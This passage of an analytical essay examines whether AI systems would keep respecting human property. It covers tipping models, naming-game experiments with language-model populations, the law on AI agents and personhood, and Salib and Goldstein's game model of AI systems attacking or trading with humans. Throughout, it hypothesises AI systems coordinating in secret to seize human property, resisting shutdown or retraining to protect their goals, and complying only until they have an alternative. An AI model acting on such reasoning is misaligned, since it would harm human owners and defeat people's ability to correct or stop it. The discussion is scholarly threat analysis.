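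Suppose a court rules, in the first case on the question, that a copy of an AI system owes the original's debts. Lenders start writing loans on that assumption. The second court then faces both a precedent and a large number of loans that would go bad if it disagreed. If the first case had involved a stolen copy, the court might have ruled the other way, and lenders would have relied on that ruling instead. Hathaway thinks that letting early cases shape later law in this way can do enough harm that courts should sometimes relax their respect for precedent.

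Bell points out in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how hard a rule is to change also depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it. This protects the rules of ownership more than it protects human owners. A great deal of law depends on the rule that a registered owner can sell, lease and mortgage property, but much less depends on the owner being human, since companies have owned land for centuries.

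### How often are people really stuck?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that costly lock-in is rarer than these models suggest. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Puffert's, distinguish three situations. In the first, an old choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen, and undoing it would cost more than it is worth. In the third, which they call third-degree path dependence, people stay with a bad choice when they could have known of a better one and reached it at a reasonable cost. They accept that the first two are common, but say that nobody has documented a real case of the third in a private market.

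They reply that Arthur's customers are too passive. If B's payoff will eventually reach 31 and A's only 19, somebody can make money by getting customers to adopt B. A company that owned B could sell it cheaply to the first customers and raise the price later. If nobody owned it, the customers could sign an agreement to adopt it together. Customers who could see the whole table and expected a hundred others to follow would choose B from the start.

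The standard example of lock-in also looks weaker than it did. David argued that typists were stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the later Dvorak layout was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had supervised the US Navy study behind many of the claims for his layout. Other studies found little or no advantage, though Puffert cites an ergonomist's estimate of about 10 per cent. In home video, VHS overtook Betamax despite Betamax's two-year head start.

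If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, human owners have reason to worry. AI systems would presumably be better at forecasting and at negotiating agreements than people buying video recorders in 1978. If they would gain more from an AI-only order, one of them could organise the move and offer early adopters a larger share of the land and companies taken from human owners.

But Liebowitz and Margolis limit their confidence to markets. Slaves could not buy their way out of slavery through ordinary exchange, and the subjects of a despot cannot write an enforceable contract to pay him to leave. They are also less sure that law reliably escapes bad paths, since judges build on earlier law and can't easily make large changes. Even so, they cite research on American statutes for limited liability companies, which found that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

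Puffert's best counterexample is the British coal wagon. Well into the twentieth century, British railways hauled small, badly maintained wagons that belonged mostly to collieries and other private owners. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But regulation required the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The savings would also have been small until most of the old wagons had gone. Nothing changed until the state nationalised the railways and the collieries after the Second World War.

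The wagon owners' legal rights kept a wasteful arrangement going for decades, even though the people paying for it knew it was wasteful. This protection lasted only until the authority that enforced those rights decided to reorganise the whole industry. Human rentiers might enjoy the same kind of protection.

### The tipping threshold

A simple model shows how many AI systems would have to leave human law before the rest gained by following. Suppose each system trades with partners drawn at random, and a share *q* of them already uses the AI-only order. Systems get *a* from a trade if both use human law, *b* if both use the AI-only order, and nothing if they use different orders. Changing orders costs *k*, which includes rewriting contracts and building new registers but not lost trade, since the zero payoff for a mismatch already accounts for that.

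A system that stays with human law meets another user of human law with probability 1 − *q*, so it can expect *a*(1 − *q*). A system that switches can expect *bq* − *k*. Switching pays when

*bq* − *k* > *a*(1 − *q*).

Collecting the terms in *q* gives

*q* > (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the tipping threshold.

| Payoff under human law, *a* | Payoff under the new order, *b* | Cost of switching, *k* | Tipping threshold |
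|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 45% |
| 10 | 12 | 3 | 59% |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 32.5% |

In the top row, the new order is 20 per cent better and switching carries no penalty. The first system to switch gets nothing instead of 10. If 40 per cent have switched, the new order yields 4.8 on average and human law yields 6, so the systems that switched do better by going back. At 50 per cent, the new order yields 6 and human law yields 5, so others switch, which makes the new order even more attractive. A population can therefore stay just below the threshold for years and then switch quickly.

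If *k* is greater than *b*, the threshold is above 100 per cent and no system switches. Even a system whose partners had all switched would lose more than it gained by joining them.

AI systems probably wouldn't face a large *k*, though. They could redraft contracts at little cost, and a system that trades often can spread a one-off cost over many trades. If it spreads a cost of 3 over ten trades, the middle row's threshold falls from 59 to about 47 per cent. With thousands of trades, the cost hardly matters. The main thing keeping such systems under human law would be the risk of being left without partners.

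Traders can also discourage one another from leaving by punishing those who do. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) describes experiments with small societies whose members' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. A threshold model based on the benefit of deviating and the penalty for standing out correctly predicted the outcome in 96 per cent of the societies. When participants chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. AI systems that boycott each other for breaking human law might likewise keep enforcing it after it stops being useful to them.

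### Moving together on a set date

The threshold matters only if systems switch separately. If they can all agree to switch at the same time, *q* jumps from 0 to 100 per cent and each system only has to compare *a* with *b* − *k*. When *b* is 12 and *k* is 0, switching together raises each system's payoff from 10 to 12. When *b* is 30 and *k* is 3, the payoff rises from 10 to 27.

With *b* at 12 and *k* at 3, each system would end up with 9 instead of 10, so nobody would sign. But they could still all switch if the change were gradual. Once 60 per cent had switched, a system could expect 4.2 from switching and 4 from staying. The rest would then switch too, and every system would be worse off than before once *k* is subtracted.

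Large groups sometimes manage to change a convention together. Over two days in 1886, separate railway companies across the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track to match the lines further north, though no government ordered them to. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single morning in September 1967.

Talk can help groups coordinate even when promises aren't binding. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which groups of six players had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. For the first three rounds, software made the three poor players pay as much as possible and the three rich players pay nothing. When the players could then choose for themselves, the rich still paid much less than the poor.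 In another version, players could announce non-binding pledges, and these groups were much more likely to avoid the disaster.

AI systems would face some extra difficulties in moving jointly against human owners. No human court would enforce an agreement to stop recognising human titles, so each system would have to trust the others or find another way to bind them. A system might promise to move and then wait to see who else did. An agreement that takes effect only once, say, 80 per cent have signed would remove most of that risk. The signatories would still have to agree on who gets what, and keep the plan from anyone who might warn the owners or the police. These obstacles come from the difficulty of conspiring and have little to do with path dependence.

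### Committed minorities and the naming game

Change can also begin without general agreement, through a committed minority of agents that always use one convention whatever the others do. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which randomly paired members of a group each pick a name for something without knowing the other's choice. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't, then play again with other partners. Nobody gets a reward for agreement across the whole group, but groups usually settle on a single name.

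In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues ran a naming game in which 194 people in ten online groups had to name a face in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers sent in confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent and won over the majority every time. In one comparison, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

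The experiment's threshold is lower than the 50 per cent the formula gives when both names earn the same reward and there is no penalty for switching. But the formula counts everyone who has switched, for any reason, while the experiment counted only the people who would never switch back. Participants also couldn't see *q* and had to guess it from the partners they had met.

A simple calculation shows how a committed quarter of a population can convert the rest. Suppose 25 per cent of agents always use a new name, and each of the others uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. By chance, about one in ten of these other agents will have seen the new name from at least three of its five partners. These agents switch, so about 33 per cent of the population now uses the new name. More agents then see it from most of their partners, and the share climbs to 40, 49 and 61 per cent,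 and then to everyone. If only 10 per cent are committed, the share stalls at about 11 per cent. When agents remember more partners, fewer of them see a majority for the new name by chance, so the committed minority has to be larger. But Centola and colleagues calculate that it can stay well below half even when people remember more than a hundred meetings. They don't expect 25 per cent to hold in every setting.

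In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the game. Each population consisted of copies of one model. An agent got 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and saw a record of its last few rounds. Its instructions described a game with one other player and never mentioned a population.

In one set of runs, the agents could choose only Q or M. With no history to go on, agents based on Llama 3.1 picked M 51 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 populations of these agents settled on M. The preference came from how the agents reacted to mixed records of success and failure, so looking only at their first choices would not have revealed it.

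The researchers then started populations in complete agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention.

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

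Flint Ashery and colleagues report a range from 2 to 67 per cent depending on the model, but the letter clearly matters too, since the Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q with no committed agents present. An established convention can evidently collapse with nobody attacking it if the way agents react to each other favours the alternative strongly enough. If this carried over to law, a developer could test one AI system, find that it respected human titles, and still not know whether a million of them would.

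These experiments used small populations of models from 2023 and 2024, with three to ten runs per test. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the number of agents changes the outcome in ways that vary by model, so results for 24 agents may not hold for 24,000.

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on who interacts with whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on networks where each agent could interact only with its neighbours. To make this practical, they used stored choice probabilities from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, instead of running the models live. On the most uneven network, nearly half of the agents had four or five neighbours, while a few hubs had dozens. The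 table gives the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, across all four models and eleven pairs of words.

| Where the committed agents sit | Most uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Least connected positions | 35% | 15% |

Results varied widely around the medians. In 15 of the cases Passaro and colleagues tested, the convention failed even with no committed agents, and in 27 it survived unless at least 95 per cent of the population was committed. But placing committed agents at hubs was never worse than placing them at random.

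An economy also has hubs, such as stock exchanges, payment companies and land registries. If AI systems ran most of them, the behaviour of a few could matter more than that of thousands of ordinary traders. Hubs might also help human owners, since a government that can't watch every AI trader could still watch the main exchanges. A committed minority of AI systems might be easier to assemble than a human one, because one company can run many copies of the same model. Such a minority could also move the population towards its final goal in stages, which *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found sometimes takes fewer committed agents than a direct attempt.

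### Why a word is weak evidence about property

Nobody owned anything under the letter Q, so no agent became poorer when a population moved to M, and none had a reason to resist. A change in property law creates losers, who can go to court, hire guards or pay others to stay loyal. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Its simulations cover behaviour that spreads by local imitation and leave out rules backed by sanctions or institutional authority, so they do not cover property law.

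Committed participants in the experiments also lost nothing by holding out. The human confederates were working for the researchers, and the committed language-model agents were programmed to repeat one letter. An AI system that insisted on an unrecognised legal order would lose business. With *a* at 10 and *b* at 12, and a quarter of traders on the new order, it would earn an average of 3 per trade while its law-abiding rivals earned 7.5. To persist, it would need large financial reserves or a goal it valued more than income.

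These differences suggest that property would be harder to overturn than a naming convention, but other differences suggest it would be easier. The agents in the naming game couldn't talk to each other or plan, and they had nothing to gain from changing letters, whereas AI systems that dispossessed humans would get the land. So the experiments are good evidence that a population of language models can hold a convention steadily and then drop it under pressure from a minority, but the percentages are very weak evidence of how large a minority it would take to end human ownership.

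### New rulers and old law

New rulers have often kept the legal system they inherited, and a human property owner might hope AI systems would do the same. But keeping the rules helps that owner only if the AI systems also keep the existing record of who owns what.

The American states broke with Britain in 1776 but kept its law. Virginia declared that year that the English common law would stay in force until the legislature changed it. New York's constitution of 1777 kept the law as it had stood on 19 April 1775, the day the fighting began. Colonial lawyers had trained on English books, and no other body of law was ready to use. Stone (1936), in *The Common Law in the United States*, still described the common law as prevailing, or steadily winning its way, in English-speaking countries.

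Most American landowners also kept their land, but those who had sided with the king often did not. In 1779 New York passed an act that named 59 people and declared their estates forfeit. In the same year Pennsylvania's legislature took the unsold land of the Penn family, the colony's founders and proprietors, and voted them £130,000 for many millions of acres. Common law courts then protected the titles of people who bought confiscated farms.

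India became independent in 1947, and its constitution of 1950 kept existing laws in force until a legislature or other competent authority changed them. The colonial penal code of 1860 lasted until 2024, and Indian courts still apply the Contract Act of 1872 and the Transfer of Property Act of 1882. But the great landlords, or zamindars, whose position the British had entrenched in 1793, lost most of their estates within a few years of independence.

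Under Bihar's law, the smallest landlords were to get 20 times their annual net income in compensation and the largest only 3 times. A court struck the law down in 1951 because it treated landlords unequally. Parliament responded within months by amending the constitution to protect such laws. The Supreme Court accepted the amendment, so the zamindars lost despite having good lawyers, a written constitution and an earlier ruling in their favour.

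Russia's revolutionaries also set out to replace the rules. On 8 November 1917 they abolished private ownership of land without compensation. They closed the old courts soon afterwards, and a year later they forbade judges to cite the laws of earlier governments. After the economy collapsed under War Communism, they brought back much of ordinary contract law. The civil code of 1922 borrowed from German and Swiss law and from a draft prepared under the tsar, but a note in the code barred former owners from reclaiming property seized in the revolution.

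The legal rules survived in America and India and partly returned in Russia, but in all three countries some owners lost their property. These cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens. It can also happen without a revolution. According to First Things' *Tradition and Creativity in Culture and Law*, English common law adapted from feudalism to constitutional monarchy without any abrupt change. Yet between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their land while the courts kept operating.

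The tipping model helps to explain the pattern. It assumed that a mismatched pair of traders gets nothing, which is reasonable if they use entirely different legal systems. Two AI systems that disagree only about human titles could still trade in everything else. Call their payoff from a mismatch *m*. The same reasoning as before gives a threshold of

(*a* − *m* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* − 2*m*).

With *a* at 10, *b* at 12, free switching and *m* at 9, the threshold is 25 per cent instead of 45. The threshold falls towards zero as *m* approaches 10. The first to strike one group off the list lose very little business, so this change is much easier to start than replacing the law.

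Human owners are safer if many other parties' transactions depend on their property. Suppose AI systems routinely lend to each other against shares in companies that humans partly own. A lender that recognises the human shareholders and a borrower that doesn't will disagree about what the collateral is worth, and many of their deals will fall through. If that brought *m* down to 5, the threshold would rise back to 42 per cent.

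## What ties AI systems to existing markets and courts

In late 2026, nearly everything an AI system does depends on human property, because it works for a company and on computers that people own. But today's systems have little choice, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a capable system would do if it had other options.

### From company tool to property owner

An AI system could come to depend on existing markets and courts in stages. A company might first have it answer customers or write software, then let it place orders and agree on prices. Later, the system might pay for its own computing power and electricity. If the law allowed it, the system might also save its earnings and buy shares, land or loans.

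| Stage | Position in late 2026 | Who holds the rights and debts |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a company's work | Common | The company |
| Making contracts in the company's name | Happens, and the law recognises it | The company |
| Starting cloud computers on a customer's account | Happens | The account holder |
| Renting computing power or electricity for itself | Conjecture | Unclear |
| Building up assets of its own | Conjecture | By default, the system's owner |

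In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The companies behind the experiment bore the loss because Claude had no money of its own.

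AI systems can depend on long-term contracts for electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, to match the power its data centres use. A model running in such a data centre needs someone to keep supplying power, but it doesn't need the power station to have human shareholders.

An AI system doesn't own the money in a wallet just because it can operate the wallet, though some systems already appear to have money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the developer Andy Ayrey ran on social media, asked for funds in 2024 and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Salib told Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that the law would not forbid OpenAI's chief executive from taking all the coins in a model's wallet, because by default they would already be his.

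Real ownership would give an AI system a larger stake in existing titles. Suppose an AI system has lent money to a company that rents a data centre from a human landlord. If other AI systems stop recognising the landlord's title, the company may face a new landlord or a lawsuit, and the loan loses value. If the lender holds 100 in such loans and expects the seizure of property to halve their value, it would need to gain more than 50 from the seized property to come out ahead. The expected loss would deter it, but only a little if the property to be divided is worth thousands.

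### Whom an AI agent's contract binds

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, allows automated programs, or "electronic agents", to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The Act's official comments treat such a program as a tool and make its user responsible for the results. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

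The term "AI agent" is misleading because in law an agent is normally a person who acts for another person, such as an employee who signs for a company. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, excludes computer programs from that definition. A customer who makes a deal with a company's AI agent is therefore dealing with the company.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

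Courts also look at what the people behind automated trades knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), an exchange had cancelled trades that programs made at about 250 times the market price. It argued before Singapore's Court of Appeal that the trades rested on a mistake and that the other side had known it. The majority asked what the other side's programmer had known when he wrote the software, found that he had not known of the mistake, and held the exchange in breach of contract.

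As AI systems have become more independent, lawmakers have kept to the same approach. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries may choose to adopt, attributes a system's actions to whoever uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

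None of this gives the system itself any legal claim. Courts can enforce an AI system's deals only when a company or a person is legally responsible for it. As Salib and Goldstein explain, people can break a promise to an AI system without penalty, and its owner can take whatever it earns or forbid the deal. Conversely, if a system escapes its owner and hires a freelancer, the freelancer can't sue the system for his wages and may struggle to find anyone else who owes them.

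### Whether an AI system can own anything

No country clearly lets an AI system own property in its own name. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an American appeals court used a machine's inability to own property as a reason to deny it copyright, since copyright is property and the statute requires an author to be able to own it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed such a law.

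Argentina's government has gone furthest towards ownership by AI. In mid-2026 it sent Congress a bill to create companies that AI agents could run, with or without human shareholders. Such a company could sign contracts and hold assets, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. But even the most autonomous kind would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

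Critics still thought the bill left humans with too little responsibility. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported in August that Patricia Bullrich, the governing party's Senate leader, would amend it to require a responsible person or legal entity, ruling out companies with no human involvement. The bill had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that Argentina would become a laboratory of artificial impunity. Even if the bill passes, AI agents will only manage assets that the company owns.

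Several American states have moved to ban AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in 12 states since 2022. Four of the bills had become law by September 2026.

| State | Year of enactment | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a person |
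| Utah | 2024 | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a person |

Tennessee's governor signed the state's law, Senate Bill 837, in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it was not among the four enacted laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. A Kentucky legislator proposed a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

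A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute that denies AI personhood, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in claiming that every such law closes the question permanently. These laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main result is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own.

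The bans on AI personhood may also leave a loophole. AI Frontiers points out that they don't address whether an AI system may run a corporation, which is a legal person. Delaware requires the directors of its corporations to be human, but the rules for limited liability companies are looser. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could set up such a company, put software in control through the company's operating agreement, and then leave it with no human members. Other scholars doubt that the statutes allow this. If the statutes do, an AI system could control great wealth through a company, even in a state that denies the system personhood.

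### Training, enforcement and coordination

An AI system might respect a human's legal title to property because its developers trained it to obey the law, or because its owner would shut it down or a court would penalise the owner if it didn't. The coordination argument concerns only a third possible motive, which is that respecting the title lets the system deal with other AI systems that use the same law.

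All three motives produce the same conduct in ordinary times, so it's impossible to tell from AI systems' record of obeying the law which motive they have. Their conduct would differ if most AI systems stopped recognising people's titles to property. A system with sound training would go on respecting those titles, and a system that feared shutdown would do so for as long as people could still shut it down. A system that had only been matching the others would stop respecting them too.

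In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers train agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which loyally break the law for their principals when they can get away with it. Under their proposal, the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights, so a law-following agent would need no wages or property.

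Training also includes developers' published rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, bars them from illegal activity. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), the rule of law is one of many values to weigh, and Claude's conscience is meant to keep it from doing terrible things that the law would permit. The difference could matter if a legislature voted to confiscate people's property. A system that simply obeyed the law would help carry out the vote, while one with a conscience might refuse.

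Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. *Emergence World* showed in simulated towns that different models already respond very differently to the same laws. But if training does work, people keep their property whatever AI systems expect of one another, as in the future Scott Alexander described.

Enforcement works well on 2026 systems because their owners can delete them, retrain them or cut off their computing power. It is less clear how a court could deter a more capable system directly. Salib and Goldstein argue that fines and criminal penalties would not deter a system any further if it already expected people to shut it down for having the wrong goals. A penalty works only if the system has something left to lose. AI Frontiers suggests that an AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a judge could punish it by cutting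 off its computing power.

Coordination also requires AI systems to have something at stake. When a company's AI agent signs a lease, the company is the party to the deal, and its owners decide which legal order to use. The agent takes part in the coordination only when it has interests of its own that depend on that choice, or enough control over the company to make the choice itself. This is why people who expect AI systems to uphold property often want to give them property of their own.

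### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed case for giving AI systems a stake in existing markets and courts. They start with systems with roughly human-level abilities and goals that only partly match ours. An AI company would want to replace a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The system can't achieve its own goals if the company shuts it down or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to suppress it.

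They model this as a game in which each side either ignores the other or attacks it, meaning it tries to disempower the other side permanently. The AI systems' payoff is listed first. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring humans. If humans ignore the AI systems, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000.

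Salib and Goldstein show that a right not to be deleted solves the problem only under some payoffs. Suppose the law still lets people put AI systems to work but stops them from destroying the systems, so that an obedient AI side gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AI systems then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AI systems alone. But if an unanswered attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is only 3,999 to share. AI systems need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so no division works. AI systems would also doubt the promise, since every concession leaves humans worse off.

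Trade avoids this because it makes both sides richer. But a buyer and a seller can face a small prisoner's dilemma of their own. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each gets 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays, and 1 if neither does. If only one performs, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so without a contract neither performs. If a contract lets the victim sue, the court awards compensation and both sides bear legal costs, leaving each with 2. Cheating then yields less than the 3 each gets from performing, so both keep the bargain.

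They would therefore let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A contract is of little use to a system if its owner can take the proceeds or anyone can rob it. Salib, talking to Filan, compared a system in that position to Apple if the company could not complain when someone emptied its bank accounts or threatened to burn down its headquarters.

People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, no court would be left to hear the case. But they could sign many small contracts, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, each side earns more from 1,667 trades, which bring it 5,001, than from attacking.

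Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights make peaceful trade the best strategy. Their own numbers support something weaker. After 2,000 trades the choice looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | 0, 5,000 | 6,000, 6,000 |

The rights have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Each side now does best by matching the other, so mutual trade and mutual attack are both equilibria, and each side still has to guess what the other will do. If AI systems put the chance that humans will trade at *p*, they can expect 6,000*p* from trading and 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) from attacking, so trading is better only if *p* is above 50 per cent. With 4,667 trades ahead, *p* needs to be only about 10 per cent.

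The model also assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/*d*. When *d* is 0.05 per cent, the series is worth 6,000, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. When *d* is 0.1 per cent, it is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades can match the attack. The break-even point is 0.06 per cent per trade, or about 20 per cent a year with daily trades and about 0.7 per cent a year with monthly trades. A small risk of the relationship ending after each trade has the same effect as discounting.

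Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, so their model leaves out what AI systems expect of each other. In the model, the AI side stays peaceful because people are useful trading partners. They add that law could still matter as a focal point even if it did not strictly bind anyone, but they mean coordination between people and AI systems. Their model is therefore a separate argument for peace, and it works only while people have something to offer that is easier for AI systems to trade for than to take.

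### What people would have to offer

Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to stay valuable even after AI systems are better at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by specialising in what it gives up least to do. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 units of research or 10 of nursing in an hour, and a person can produce 1 unit of research or 5 of nursing. The system is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each unit of nursing, while the person gives up only 0.2. The system therefore gains by doing research and hiring the person to do the nursing.

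This depends on AI time being scarce. If running another copy of the system costs less than feeding a person, making the copy is cheaper than hiring the person. By definition, nobody would still want the labour of owners who live on rent in 2100.

Others who favour bringing AI systems into the legal order put more weight on capital. When the first highly capable systems arrive, people will own the data centres, factories and power stations, and will have the money to buy what those systems produce. An AI-run company could build from scratch in a desert, but it would grow faster by obeying the law and leasing what already exists. If the law-abiding company doubled in size every year and the one in the desert every two years, after six years the first would be 64 times its original size and the second 8 times. On this view, AI systems would accept human rents and taxes as long as these cost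 less than leaving.

This explains why an AI-run company would not walk away from the human economy better than it explains why AI systems would not take the factories, because a factory can produce just as much after its owner has lost it, whereas a nurse has to be alive and willing to work. The advantage may not last either. If AI-owned capital started at 1 per cent of the total and grew by 30 per cent a year, while human-owned capital grew by 5 per cent, AI systems would own half of all capital in about 22 years.

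Assadi's version does not require people to supply labour or to own more capital than AI systems do. But the AI systems in it must own something, or have other claims that depend on the same law, because they leave people's property alone only to keep their own titles secure.

### Who would build an AI that keeps its wages?

Filan objects that a company has little reason to create AI systems that own their earnings. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model whose copies earn $300 million a year after running costs. If the copies keep all of it, the developer never recovers its investment. If the developer takes half under a contract, it breaks even in less than seven years, but investors would choose a rival whose system handed over everything and broke even in just over three.

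Filan also asks why rights would be needed if developers can train AI systems to hand over their wages. A system that reliably gives its earnings to its owner already does what people want with money, and developers might be able to train it to respect people's land as well. If developers can't train a system to hand over its wages, it is a poor investment and perhaps a dangerous one.

The best reply is that developers may not be able to tell whether a system hands over its wages willingly or only because it has no alternative. A system of the second kind might comply for years, then stop as soon as it has an alternative. Rights would offer some protection when training only seems to have worked, because they would give such a system a lawful way to pursue its own goals.

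But a developer that bought this insurance would pay the full cost and receive only a small part of the benefit. Salib and Goldstein notice the same imbalance in decisions to shut down an AI system, where the company gets the benefit while everyone shares the risk that the system fights back. Companies are therefore unlikely to grant AI systems wages and property unless governments require it. The four American states that have legislated on AI personhood have ruled it out.

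This is a bigger problem for Assadi than for Salib and Goldstein, who propose changing the law and can admit that the market won't make that change by itself. In Assadi's picture of 2100, AI systems have spent decades earning wages and buying shares. If developers keep the wages, the systems may become very capable but own nothing, and so have no property titles to protect.

Even if governments did grant the rights, AI systems might not keep much at risk. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents Claudio Zucca's argument that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could divide a business among many of them, each with little money. If a business with $10 million split into 100 entities with $100,000 each, and one of them caused $2 million of damage, the victims could recover only $100,000. Zucca also points out that many entities may run on the same model,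 so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Dividing assets this way would also weaken the tie to existing law, because an AI system could break the rules through an entity it was willing to lose.

Rights might also make an AI system harder to stop. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be disastrous, and recommends keeping natural persons in control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman are among those who worry that rights would outlaw the off-switch needed for a dangerous system.

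Alexander and Simon reply that American law already balances one person's rights against another's safety. They think it would allow an AI system to be reversibly suspended, with its weights and state stored, in nearly every case that matters for safety, although permanent deletion would be harder to justify. A suspended system could in principle keep its property and return to it. It would therefore have less reason to fight than a system facing deletion, though it would still have to trust people to switch it back on.

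## Why taking human property could unsettle property among AIs

An AI system that owns shares or has lent money has a reason to care whether other owners' property is safe. If a group of AI systems took everything that people own, every remaining owner would have to consider whether a similar group might later take its holdings too, and fear of this could deter the seizure.

### From one seizure to general distrust

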